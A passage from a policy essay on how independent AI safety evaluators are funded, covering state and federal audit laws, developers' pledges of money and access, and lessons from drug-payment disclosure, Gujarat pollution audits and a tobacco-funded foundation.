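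The Act does not define "financial interest". The term plainly covers a shareholding but not an ordinary audit fee, since the Act allows such fees. It is unclear whether the term covers Accenture's business promoting Anthropic's tools, and therefore whether Accenture could audit Anthropic under this law.

The audit is also narrower than most of the work described so far. The auditor has to assess whether the developer complied with its published safety framework and its reporting duties, and could do so without testing a model. Outside tests of a new model fall under a looser rule, which requires the developer to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" and might be satisfied by a single sentence that names no evaluator.

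The Act exempts the unredacted audit report and the auditor's working papers from freedom of information requests, so a journalist could not use one to obtain a fee recorded in those documents, even if they reached the state.

Illinois will also collect information on who owns the developers, which matters for evaluators funded by investors in AI companies. A privately held developer must tell the state about anyone who owns 5% or more of it. For a listed company the threshold is 50%, although American securities rules already make most holders of more than 5% identify themselves. If a donor owned 1% of a company worth $1 trillion, the company would not have to report that $10 billion stake to the state.

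New York's RAISE Act will probably reveal less than the Illinois law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois closely followed the structure of the amended New York law and of California's earlier frontier law, SB 53, but added the independent audit. Without audit reports, New Yorkers will have no equivalent list of auditors and their conflicts.

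### California's rules for evaluators

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026 that mostly regulate evaluators. SB 813 lets the state designate evaluators it recognises as having expertise in AI risk as "independent verification organizations". The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary, and developers do not have to hire a designated evaluator.

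Developers may still have a reason to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is, under the law, relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer that expected lawsuits might therefore pay for an audit to help protect itself in court.

Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a designated evaluator may charge the developer "reasonable market rates" as long as the fee does not depend on the results. Apollo Research already has a similar policy. The evaluator must also report annually to a state agency and the legislature any changes in its funding that bear on its independence. An evaluator that received 90% of its income from one developer every year would have no change to report. The state might learn about this dependence from the evaluator's original application, because the agency must consider how applicants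 manage conflicts of interest.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before they sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires them to give their contact details, certifications and methods, among other things, but not their clients, fees or sources of funding. The auditor delivers its report to the company it audited, and the law requires neither of them to publish it. METR might not have to register if it only tested what models can do, since the law covers audits of the controls and processes a company needs for legal compliance.

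AB 1405 has fairly detailed rules on independence. An auditor cannot assess a system it helped design or assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law bans this only while the audit is under way. Licensed accountants satisfy these rules by following their profession's standards, which could make it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market.

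Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, told MLex (2026) that California was building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. Researchers could at least use the registry to find auditors and ask them about their income.

### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would come closest to revealing how much evaluators depend on developers. LegiScan (2026) lists it as introduced on 23 July 2026 and pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

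The bill would require two kinds of outside review. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit, on almost the same terms as in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would assess the developer continuously and report to the department at least every six months.

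The bill would require licensed evaluators to report their funding sources and how they generate revenue. If the department asked for amounts, it could calculate each evaluator's dependence share and might find, for example, that one received 60% of its income from the developer it was assessing. The bill leaves the details to later regulations and does not specify whether the public would see these reports. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would have to report to Congress each year on the evaluators' independence from the AI industry, but it would not routinely publish information about individual payments.

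A licensed evaluator could also subcontract part of its work. If a consultancy charged a developer $5 million and paid $1 million of it to a small biosecurity group, the consultancy's revenue would still include the full $5 million, so adding the two organisations' revenue would count $1 million twice.

The bill uses a spending total only to decide which developers it covers. That total combines evaluation with training, development and security. A developer that spent $10 billion would reach the same threshold whether $10 million of it or none of it went to evaluation.

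### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators for models that may pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. They can go without one if the model is similar to another already known to be safe, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and fail to find one.

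The companies share available reports from these evaluators with the European Commission's AI Office and explain why they chose those evaluators. The AI Office can therefore learn who tested a model, but the public may get only a summary. The Code covers evaluators' qualifications and access but does not require companies to report the fees they pay.

### What existing filings can show

METR's 2024 income figures come from Form 990, the annual tax return that American nonprofits publish. The form can show that an evaluator earns fees but not which developers pay them, and the public version for a charity leaves out donors' names.

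Form 990 is more useful for tracing money from the funder's side. An American nonprofit that gives another American organisation more than $5,000 in grants generally has to list the recipient and the amount. This makes the returns of the Meridian Institute and the Frontier Model Forum a good place to look for the individual AI Safety Fund grants that the Forum has not published. The returns may be incomplete, because grants to foreign organisations appear in less detail and a nonprofit might record some payments as contracts.

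Small British companies have been able to leave their profit and loss account out of their public filings, so a reader may see an evaluator's assets and debts but not its income. Larger companies publish their revenue but do not normally have to name their customers.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. It is useful for comparing companies' openness, but it does not record payments, and a company can raise its score without paying evaluators more.

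Before selling shares to the public, a company must publish a prospectus that includes the information that matters to investors. Few evaluation contracts are large enough to matter. A $1 million fee would be about 0.01% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to reports on its filing. Anthropic's plan to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation alongside Accenture is more likely to interest investors, but a prospectus could mention the plan without separating Accenture's fees from Anthropic's own costs.

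In-kind support is especially easy to miss. METR took no fee for its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, but according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the work used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI. None of the four state laws would have required OpenAI to disclose that figure.

### One budget under three definitions

Even if a law required developers to report their total spending on safety evaluation, readers might learn little from the figure unless the law defined "safety evaluation." Suppose a developer has the following annual budget.

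| Item | Amount (millions of dollars) | Outside tests only | All safety tests | All testing and safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees to independent evaluators | 4 | Included | Included | Included |
| Fee to a consultancy whose report the developer can rewrite | 1 | Included | Included | Included |
| Staff and computing for the developer's own safety tests | 35 | | Included | Included |
| Product tests, such as coding and mathematics benchmarks | 60 | | | Included |
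| Safeguards, monitoring and security | 100 | | | Included |
| **Total** | **200** | **5** | **40** | **200** |
| **Independent evaluators' share** | | **80%** | **10%** | **2%** |

Independent evaluators receive $4 million under every definition, but their reported share varies by a factor of 40. A developer wanting to look generous to outsiders would prefer the first definition, while one wanting to show a large commitment to safety would prefer the third, because it could announce $200 million.

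Each definition has a reasonable use. The first shows which outsiders the developer hires, and the second shows how much of its testing they do. The third is the hardest to defend as a measure of evaluation, because a security guard or a content filter does not test a model, but a company might sincerely describe all of that spending as safety work.

A rule can therefore change the share or only its appearance. Under the second definition, the developer could double the share from 10% to 20% by paying independent evaluators another $5 million:

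$$\frac{4 + 5}{40 + 5} = \frac{9}{45} = 20\%$$

It could report the same increase without paying anyone more, by reclassifying $20 million of its own safety tests as product tests:

$$\frac{4}{40 - 20} = \frac{4}{20} = 20\%$$

The second change is not necessarily dishonest, because some tests, such as those that look for software flaws, fit under either heading. An outsider who saw only the percentage could not tell the two cases apart.

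If developers had to publish each item separately, readers could choose their own definition, which would solve much of this problem. In-kind support would also need its own line. If the invented developer also supplied free credits, as OpenAI reportedly did for METR, and their list price was $400,000, counting them would raise the share under the second definition from 10% to 10.9%.

### Disclosure, audit duties and minimum spending

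A disclosure rule would make the $4 million in this budget visible without directly changing that amount. The rule might still affect later payments if donors or customers criticised the developer for spending so little.

An audit duty creates demand by requiring the developer to buy an audit it might not have bought otherwise. Suppose the invented developer must pay $2 million for an annual compliance audit. The effect on independent evaluators depends on who gets the work and where the money comes from.

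| How the developer responds | Independent evaluators receive | Share of all safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| It adds $2 million to the budget and hires an independent auditor | $6 million | 14.3% |
| It adds $2 million and hires a firm that fails the test of independence | $4 million | 9.5% |
| It hires an independent auditor but cuts other independent evaluators' fees by $2 million | $4 million | 10% |

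These figures count the compliance audit as a safety test, which overstates the amount of testing if the auditor only checks documents and procedures. In the last case, the share stays at 10%, but evaluators have half as much money to test the models themselves. A new audit requirement could therefore reduce the kind of work that METR and Apollo do, even though more organisations would be checking the developer.

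Demand for audits also depends on the penalty for skipping them. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, including failing to get an audit, and up to $3 million for later ones. If an audit cost $5 million, a developer that cared only about money might prefer the fine, though bad publicity would probably deter it. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued. Skipping an audit for a month could then cost about $30 million, so hiring an auditor would almost certainly be cheaper.

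None of the rules in the first table sets a minimum amount or percentage of spending. If a law required 10% of "safety evaluation spending" to go to independent evaluators, the invented developer would already comply under the first two definitions. Under the third, it would have to pay them about $18 million more, assuming it cut nothing else, so it would have a strong reason to lobby over the definition.

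Requiring a minimum percentage of spending to go to independent evaluation would also give the developer an incentive to do less testing of its own. It could meet a higher minimum by cutting its in-house budget, which would make the models less safe. Requiring a fixed amount, perhaps linked to revenue, would avoid that problem.

From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to share the cost of administering the Act, in proportions set by the state. The Act does not set aside any of this money for evaluators, but a legislature could collect contributions in a similar way for the compulsory fund proposed by Kalkar and colleagues.

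### What happened when drug companies disclosed payments

American medicine provides some evidence of how disclosure affects payments. Drug and medical device makers have had to record their payments to doctors since 2013, and the federal government publishes the records in the Open Payments database. Each entry lists the company, the recipient, the amount and the type of payment. The database covers meals and travel as well as cash, so a similar register for AI evaluation could include API credits as well as fees.

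Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (2021), found that publicly disclosing payments reduced them on average, but the decline was smaller among the doctors who had received the most before disclosure.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Patients might welcome fewer free dinners from drug companies, since the dinners may influence what doctors prescribe, but evaluation fees pay for work the public needs. If disclosure made evaluators embarrassed to accept developers' money, more of them might refuse it, as METR does, and the pass-through share would fall. Evaluators who refused it and had no generous donors might have to run fewer tests.

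A public register of fees could also help evaluators. Apollo asks for fair market value, but almost no prices are public, and a register would show it what other evaluators charge. For that comparison to be useful, the register would need to describe the work as well as the fee, since a four-day test and a four-month placement should not cost the same.

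## Pledges followed to payment

No law yet requires a developer to publish what it pays evaluators, so outsiders often have to rely mainly on the developer's public promises. They can check whether a promise was kept if it names an amount, a deadline and a recipient, and if someone outside the company can see the records. Most promises AI developers have made since 2023 lack at least two of these.

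### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

The best-documented dispute is over resources for a team inside a company rather than for outside evaluators, but it is still useful because people close to the team later described what it received.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem, but it named no one to check that it provided this computing power.

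OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". One source disagreed with the others about when the trouble started. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

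Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how one reads it. Suppose the company had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it was due 20 units in each of the four years, 5 units a year, or one or two units a year at first and most of them in the fourth. A single unit in the first year would break the promise under the first two readings but not the third.

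The pledge's recipient was also unclear. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so it could count alignment work done elsewhere in the company toward the pledge. There is strong evidence that the Superalignment team received less than the promised amount, but only OpenAI can calculate whether the company as a whole will have spent that amount by July 2027.

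In August 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reaffirmed the pledge in different terms. He promised at least 20% of the company's computing resources for safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. If OpenAI's capacity had grown from 100 units to 1,000, the 2023 promise would still provide 20 units and the new one 200. But "safety measures" is much broader than research on controlling superintelligence and could include filters on ChatGPT.

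OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 employees and was co-led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, but it still lost out when other projects wanted the same chips. This should discourage any outside evaluator who is promised computing power.

### The 2023 and 2024 commitments on outside testing

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Improve the News' *Leading tech firms agree to White House AI safeguards* notes that the agreements did not specify who would hold the companies accountable. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", naming independent third-party evaluators as one example of who might run them. They promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit,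 in France, but set no deadline for outside tests.

Some outside testing followed the pledges. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had worked with METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and the American and British government institutes. It said it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". The AI Safety Fund also came partly out of the White House commitments.

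Neither text set a standard for judging whether this activity was enough. A company could have kept both promises without paying an outside evaluator anything, because unpaid tests and government tests count as external. A year after the White House commitments, Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, said in *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate* that without comprehensive federal legislation, the best the US could do was demand that companies follow through.

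### The promises to embed evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in an essay on 12 September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside the company. Anthropic describes this as a commitment "to embed evaluators within Anthropic" with "access comparable to an employee's". Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Mother Jones quotes him as saying "employee-like access". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

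Anthropic moved quickly, naming Accenture six days after the essay and giving METR near-employee access after 33 days. METR has since published a report from inside the company, so outsiders can confirm that Anthropic delivered to at least one evaluator. They can't yet confirm this for Accenture, because many details of its work were unsettled when Anthropic announced it.

OpenAI took 65 days to sign agreements with its four assessors. In October, it said it was "actively finalizing contracts" and would give details within weeks, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It did so, but it is less clear that it kept its larger promise. Mowshowitz thinks the access falls short of that promise, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive than what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal".

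Access also depends on whether staff feel free to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in October, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

Neither chief executive's promise included money. The only sum is the $1 billion or more that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest over five years, and they describe its purpose differently. Anthropic wrote of "building capacity in this area", meaning independent evaluation. Accenture wrote that the money would go into "AI safety" and, in its subheading, "building AI safely", which could cover much of what an AI company does anyway. Anyone checking the $1 billion in 2031 would first have to choose which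 of these three purposes to check it against. Under Accenture's legal notice, statements marked by words such as "expects" are not "promises that goals or targets will be met". Listed companies routinely print such notices, and this one covers only Accenture's statement.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* reports four points, two of which concern the companies' own staff. The companies will monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and will empower an internal team to make sure those controls work.

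The promise that matters for evaluators is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR quotes it. A developer can meet it by working with one outsider, who need not test models. OpenAI described its own obligation as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro, and a firm could assess controls largely by reading documents and interviewing staff. Accounting firms have noticed the promise, and within six weeks of the signing Duggan (2026) wrote *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* for company boards on behalf of EY, which sells audits.

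OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible but finds it telling that OpenAI cited the Accord and not Altman's earlier, much stronger promise. With two promises on the same subject, OpenAI can choose to report on the easier one.

| Promise | Amount | Deadline | Recipient | Who checks | What outsiders can verify by late November 2026 |
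|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 | 20% of what it had secured | July 2027 | Superalignment team, perhaps others | No one named | OpenAI closed the team; it has published no usage figures |
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | None for testing | None | No one named | Outsiders tested some models |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | None | None for testing | Types of evaluator only | No one named | Outsiders tested some models |
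| Amodei, 2026 | None | None | None | No one named | METR has near-employee access |
| Altman, 2026 | None | None | None | No one named | Four agreements, with narrower access |
| White House Accord, 2026 | None reported | None reported | Any independent auditor or evaluator | No legal enforcement | Anthropic and OpenAI have named evaluators |

Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI do not appear to have named evaluators under the Accord.

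### Recent promises of money

In autumn 2026, developers also announced several sums for outside research and public benefit. Most of that money cannot or probably will not pay for safety evaluation.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation promised $15 million on 15 October for mathematicians who review research produced by AI. Such review is needed, since OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three the next day because of a sign mistake. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) describes the $15 million as "money and resources", and only the amount of OpenAI's share, $5 million, is public. If the other $10 million consisted entirely of AI tools and computing time, mathematicians would receive at most $5 million in cash. The Simons Foundation, not the developers, will choose the recipients through a proposal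 process. Checking proofs helps assess a model's ability but provides very little evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

OpenAI has pledged $2 million to help researchers develop tools to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). The research teams control their conclusions, and negative or inconclusive findings will also be published. These terms are better than those OpenAI's published contract excerpts offer evaluators. OpenAI has not named the teams, the timetable or the division of the money, so outsiders cannot yet check whether the teams have received any of it.

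Anthropic has a $5 million grant programme, under the heading "better evaluations", for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. This programme and the children's fund are the new funding pledges most likely to pay for evaluation. Together they total $7 million, less than the AI Safety Fund awarded in its two rounds.

Anthropic has made by far the largest pledge. On 18 October it said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Boston 25 News reports that investors valued the company at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year. At that valuation, the stake would be worth about $50 billion, and one-thousandth of it would be over five times what the AI Safety Fund awarded.

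Very little of this is certain. Stockholders have to approve the fund. It could also receive another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value, but Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the board decides whether to grant these shares and that the starting value is undisclosed. Anthropic, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, said it "might explore" using the fund for large donations to nonprofits or payments to specific populations. It gave the labour market as an example and did not mention evaluation.

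Anthropic plans to set up the fund as a limited liability company that it wholly owns, which would have no minimum annual payout and fewer duties to disclose than a private foundation. An American private foundation generally has to distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, which would be $2.5 billion on $50 billion. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the announcement was "more of an intention to do things in the future" than an act now.

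Even if the fund did support evaluators, the money would still be routed through a developer, because Anthropic would own the body that chose the recipients. METR would presumably refuse it. An evaluator that accepted Anthropic shares would also have a direct financial interest in their price, unless it sold them immediately.

| Promise | Stated amount | Who chooses recipients | Could it pay for safety evaluation? |
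|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians reviewing AI research | $15 million in money and resources | Simons Foundation | Hardly |
| AI and children | $2 million | Not stated | Yes, if the teams test models |
| AI and wellbeing | $5 million | Presumably Anthropic | Yes |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, perhaps $50 billion | A company Anthropic owns | In principle |

### How the design of a promise affects the evaluator

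Suppose a developer promises an evaluator $3 million over three years. After the first year, the evaluator publishes a finding so damaging that the developer wants to stop paying. Whether the developer can stop depends on how the two sides arranged the funding.

| Design | Received in the first year | The other $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise without a contract | $1 million | The developer can keep it |
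| Contract for a fixed amount | $1 million | The evaluator can sue for it |
| Escrow (a neutral third party holds the money) | $1 million | The third party pays it on schedule |
| Milestones judged by the developer | $1 million | The developer can reject the next report |
| Matching of other donors' gifts | Up to $1 million | It depends on other donors as well as the developer |
| Unrestricted grant paid in advance | $3 million | The evaluator already has it |
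| Free model use | Credits worth $1 million | The developer can switch off access |

There seems to be little evidence on how these designs have worked for AI evaluators, so the comparison rests mostly on incentives.

Fixing the amount in advance makes a broken promise easy to spot. Anthropic's Claude Corps, a fellowship programme that places people in nonprofits, is a good example from outside evaluation. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic promised at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each, plus free use of its model Claude. That is at least $4 million in cash, and a reporter could check it by calling the hosts. A percentage, like OpenAI's 20%, can't be checked without the company's internal totals. But a percentage can grow with the company, while a fixed $3 million buys less work each year if researchers' salaries keep rising.

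Escrow protects the evaluator if the developer changes its mind or runs out of money, but how well it does so depends on the rule for releasing the funds. If the developer has to approve each payment, it has almost as much power as before. Escrow also doesn't speed up the choice of recipients. The AI Safety Fund's second-round applicants waited about ten months for the results even though the fund had already raised money.

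Paying by milestone, unlike paying in advance, gives the payer some assurance that work is getting done. But a developer that decides whether the evaluator has reached a milestone can punish a bad result if the milestone is to "deliver a satisfactory report". Requiring the evaluator to "deliver a report that follows the agreed method" leaves it free to reach any conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by having an administrator who never sees the findings make the decision.

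Matching limits dependence automatically. If a developer adds $m$ dollars for every dollar from other donors, and the evaluator has no other income, its dependence share is

$$\frac{m}{1+m}$$

The developer supplies 50% of the combined money when it matches gifts one for one and 20% when it adds 25 cents to the dollar. But matching favours evaluators who already have rich donors. METR could attract a large match if it wanted one, while a small team with no donors would get nothing. Anthropic already matches shares that employees pledge to charity, and about half of employees take part.

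An unrestricted grant lets the evaluator choose its own questions and keep staff between projects. But it makes the pass-through share harder to calculate, because the evaluator may spend part of the money on research other than evaluation. The payer also takes more risk, since it cannot withhold money if the evaluator does poor work.

In-kind promises cost developers the least. They are also probably the most likely to be kept at least in part, because switching on an account takes minutes, but they are easy to reverse.

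A developer that wanted its money to arrive and its evaluators to feel free would do well to combine several of these features. It would put a fixed sum in escrow, to be released when the evaluator delivers a report, and let someone else choose the evaluator. None of the pledges described above does all of this, though the Simons Foundation's role comes closest on the choice of recipients. Even then, the evaluator would hope for another grant when the money ran out, so a longer commitment would help more than a slightly larger one.

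### Are pledges worth having?

The strongest argument for pledges is their speed. METR had access to Anthropic's systems within five weeks of Amodei's essay, while the first audits under Illinois's law will come about 18 months after it was signed.

Pledges can also change as the work changes. In 2023, "outside testing" mostly meant probing a finished model. By 2026, evaluators wanted to watch models in training, and two companies could agree to some of that without waiting for a legislature. Developers also acted before legislatures on funding. The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in April 2024, before any American state required an audit of a frontier developer.

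A written promise is useful even when the company falls short of it. Kahn could report the shortfall because OpenAI had published a figure, which Altman restated after Leike complained in public. Mowshowitz could compare OpenAI's agreements with Altman's statements only because Altman had made a commitment.

The first objection to pledges is that control largely stays with the companies being evaluated, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A company can also stop paying if its priorities change, while an evaluator that hired five people on the strength of a pledge still has to pay them.

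Critics also worry that pledges replace laws. Trump has praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing", and CNBC reports that critics compare self-policing to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. The worry is reasonable at the federal level, where NPR took the Accord as a signal that no regulation was coming for now. The states are more encouraging, since Illinois, New York and California all passed laws after the 2023 commitments.

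Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". A series of voluntary gifts doesn't give them one, so pledges look more useful as initial funding than as lasting income.

### What happened to $49.5 billion for racial justice

After a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, America's 50 most valuable public companies and their foundations pledged a total of $49.5 billion to address racial inequality. A year later, The Washington Post tried to trace the money in *Corporate America's $50 billion promise to confront racial justice*, using data from 44 of the companies as well as their public statements and reports.

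Of the total, $45.2 billion, or more than 90%, consisted of loans or investments from which the companies could profit, and over half of that was mortgages. Inside Philanthropy's *All Talk?* called the headline sum "somewhat deceptive" for that reason. Grants came to $4.2 billion. About $71 million was for criminal justice reform, the cause closest to Floyd's death, according to TheGrio's *Only $71M given to criminal justice reform orgs out of billions pledged* (2021).

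| Part of the pledges | Amount | Share of $49.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and investments | $45.2 billion | 91% |
| Outright grants | $4.2 billion | 8.5% |
| Criminal justice reform | $71 million | 0.14% |
| Confirmed as paid by August 2021 | At least $1.7 billion | At least 3.4% |

The last row is a minimum, because only 37 companies confirmed payments and seven refused to say how much they had spent. Some pledges also ran for years, so a low figure after 15 months does not prove that anyone broke a promise. Loans can also help borrowers a lot, but a nonprofit that read the headline and expected grants would have overestimated the available money about twelvefold.

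The nearest equivalent to a mortgage in AI evaluation funding is the $1 billion that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to "invest", since Accenture could spend its part on building a business that sells evaluations. Free credits also resemble mortgages, but because they raise the announced total at relatively low cost to the giver.

Later pledges on racial equity were no easier to follow. McKinsey's *Following the money for racial justice* found that most commitments made since 2021 gave no breakdown of how companies would use the money. Some companies paid into pooled initiatives whose leaders decided how to spend it. Such a company can truthfully report that it has paid in full before any intended recipient has received a dollar, as could a developer that paid into a pooled fund for evaluators.

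## Evidence from other industries on who pays the inspector

Some of the strongest evidence on whether an inspector's findings depend on who pays comes from factories in Gujarat, India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose and paid the environmental auditors at about half of 473 plants, then measured how accurate the auditors' reports were.

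### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. The auditor was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send the readings to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

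Low prices suggest that many auditors skipped the measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants under this system reported paying 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 plants to it and left 240 under the old rules. The new system had four parts:

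- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

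The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the trial does not show whether the plants would have been willing to pay into one.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Audit reports under the old system were very unreliable. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

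Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, but the evidence for this is weaker. The average drop was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). It came mostly from water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants also had a large influence on the average, and the estimated drop shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, describes the result in its summary *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which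 makes the finding on air sound firmer than it is.

The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because they risked the harshest penalties. When the regulator found readings more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's power. For readings only slightly above the limit, the figure was under 10%.

More checking achieved little without such a threat. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) also reports a separate test in which retired regulatory staff raised the number of inspections at some plants from about two a year to four. The regulator cited those plants for more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant drop in their pollution.

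### Why the parts of the trial can't be separated

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes also depend on each other. If a central pool paid a fixed fee but plants still chose their auditors, the plants could look for lenient ones. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements. An auditor who got a higher fee but faced no re-checks could keep the extra money.

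There are some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. When accuracy bonuses began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend. The researchers think the bonuses caused this, but they did not randomise the timing, so something else may have changed at the start of that year. They also found tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at old-system plants after learning that re-checks could happen there too.

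The trial can't show whether a central pool helps by itself, which would be the most useful thing to know for AI funding. It isn't clear that Gujarat's later policy needed one. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL says that plants pay a fixed cost for the audit under the statewide scheme. They still supply the money, but they can't choose the auditor or bargain over the price. This is close to the rule Miles Brundage suggested for AI, that companies can pay for an audit but not select the auditor.

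The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and re-checkers might learn to collude over a longer period. They estimate the new system's costs at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but call these figures "far from definitive".

### A foundation funded by one tobacco company

A pool protects an evaluator only if the people running it are independent of those who pay into it. Bak-Coleman cites the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World as a warning. The cigarette maker Philip Morris International set it up in 2017 and pledged $80 million a year for 12 years. The foundation described itself as independent and said it would fund research to end smoking.

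The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's tax returns let outsiders see how it used its money. *The Philip Morris-funded Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* (Legg, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) found that it received $80 million in 2018. That year it spent $6.46 million on research grants, equal to 8% of its income, as well as $7.59 million on communications and $7.03 million on staff. The paper concluded that the foundation served a key public relations function for Philip Morris.

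The 8% figure is accurate but is a poor guide to later years, because a new foundation would struggle to give away $80 million responsibly in its first full year. The table covers those later years, using figures from STOP's *5 Years In, 5 Questions to Ask* (2023) and Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*.

| Year | Received from Philip Morris (millions of dollars) | Grants in the US, UK and EU (millions of dollars) | Grants as a share of income |
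|---|---|---|---|
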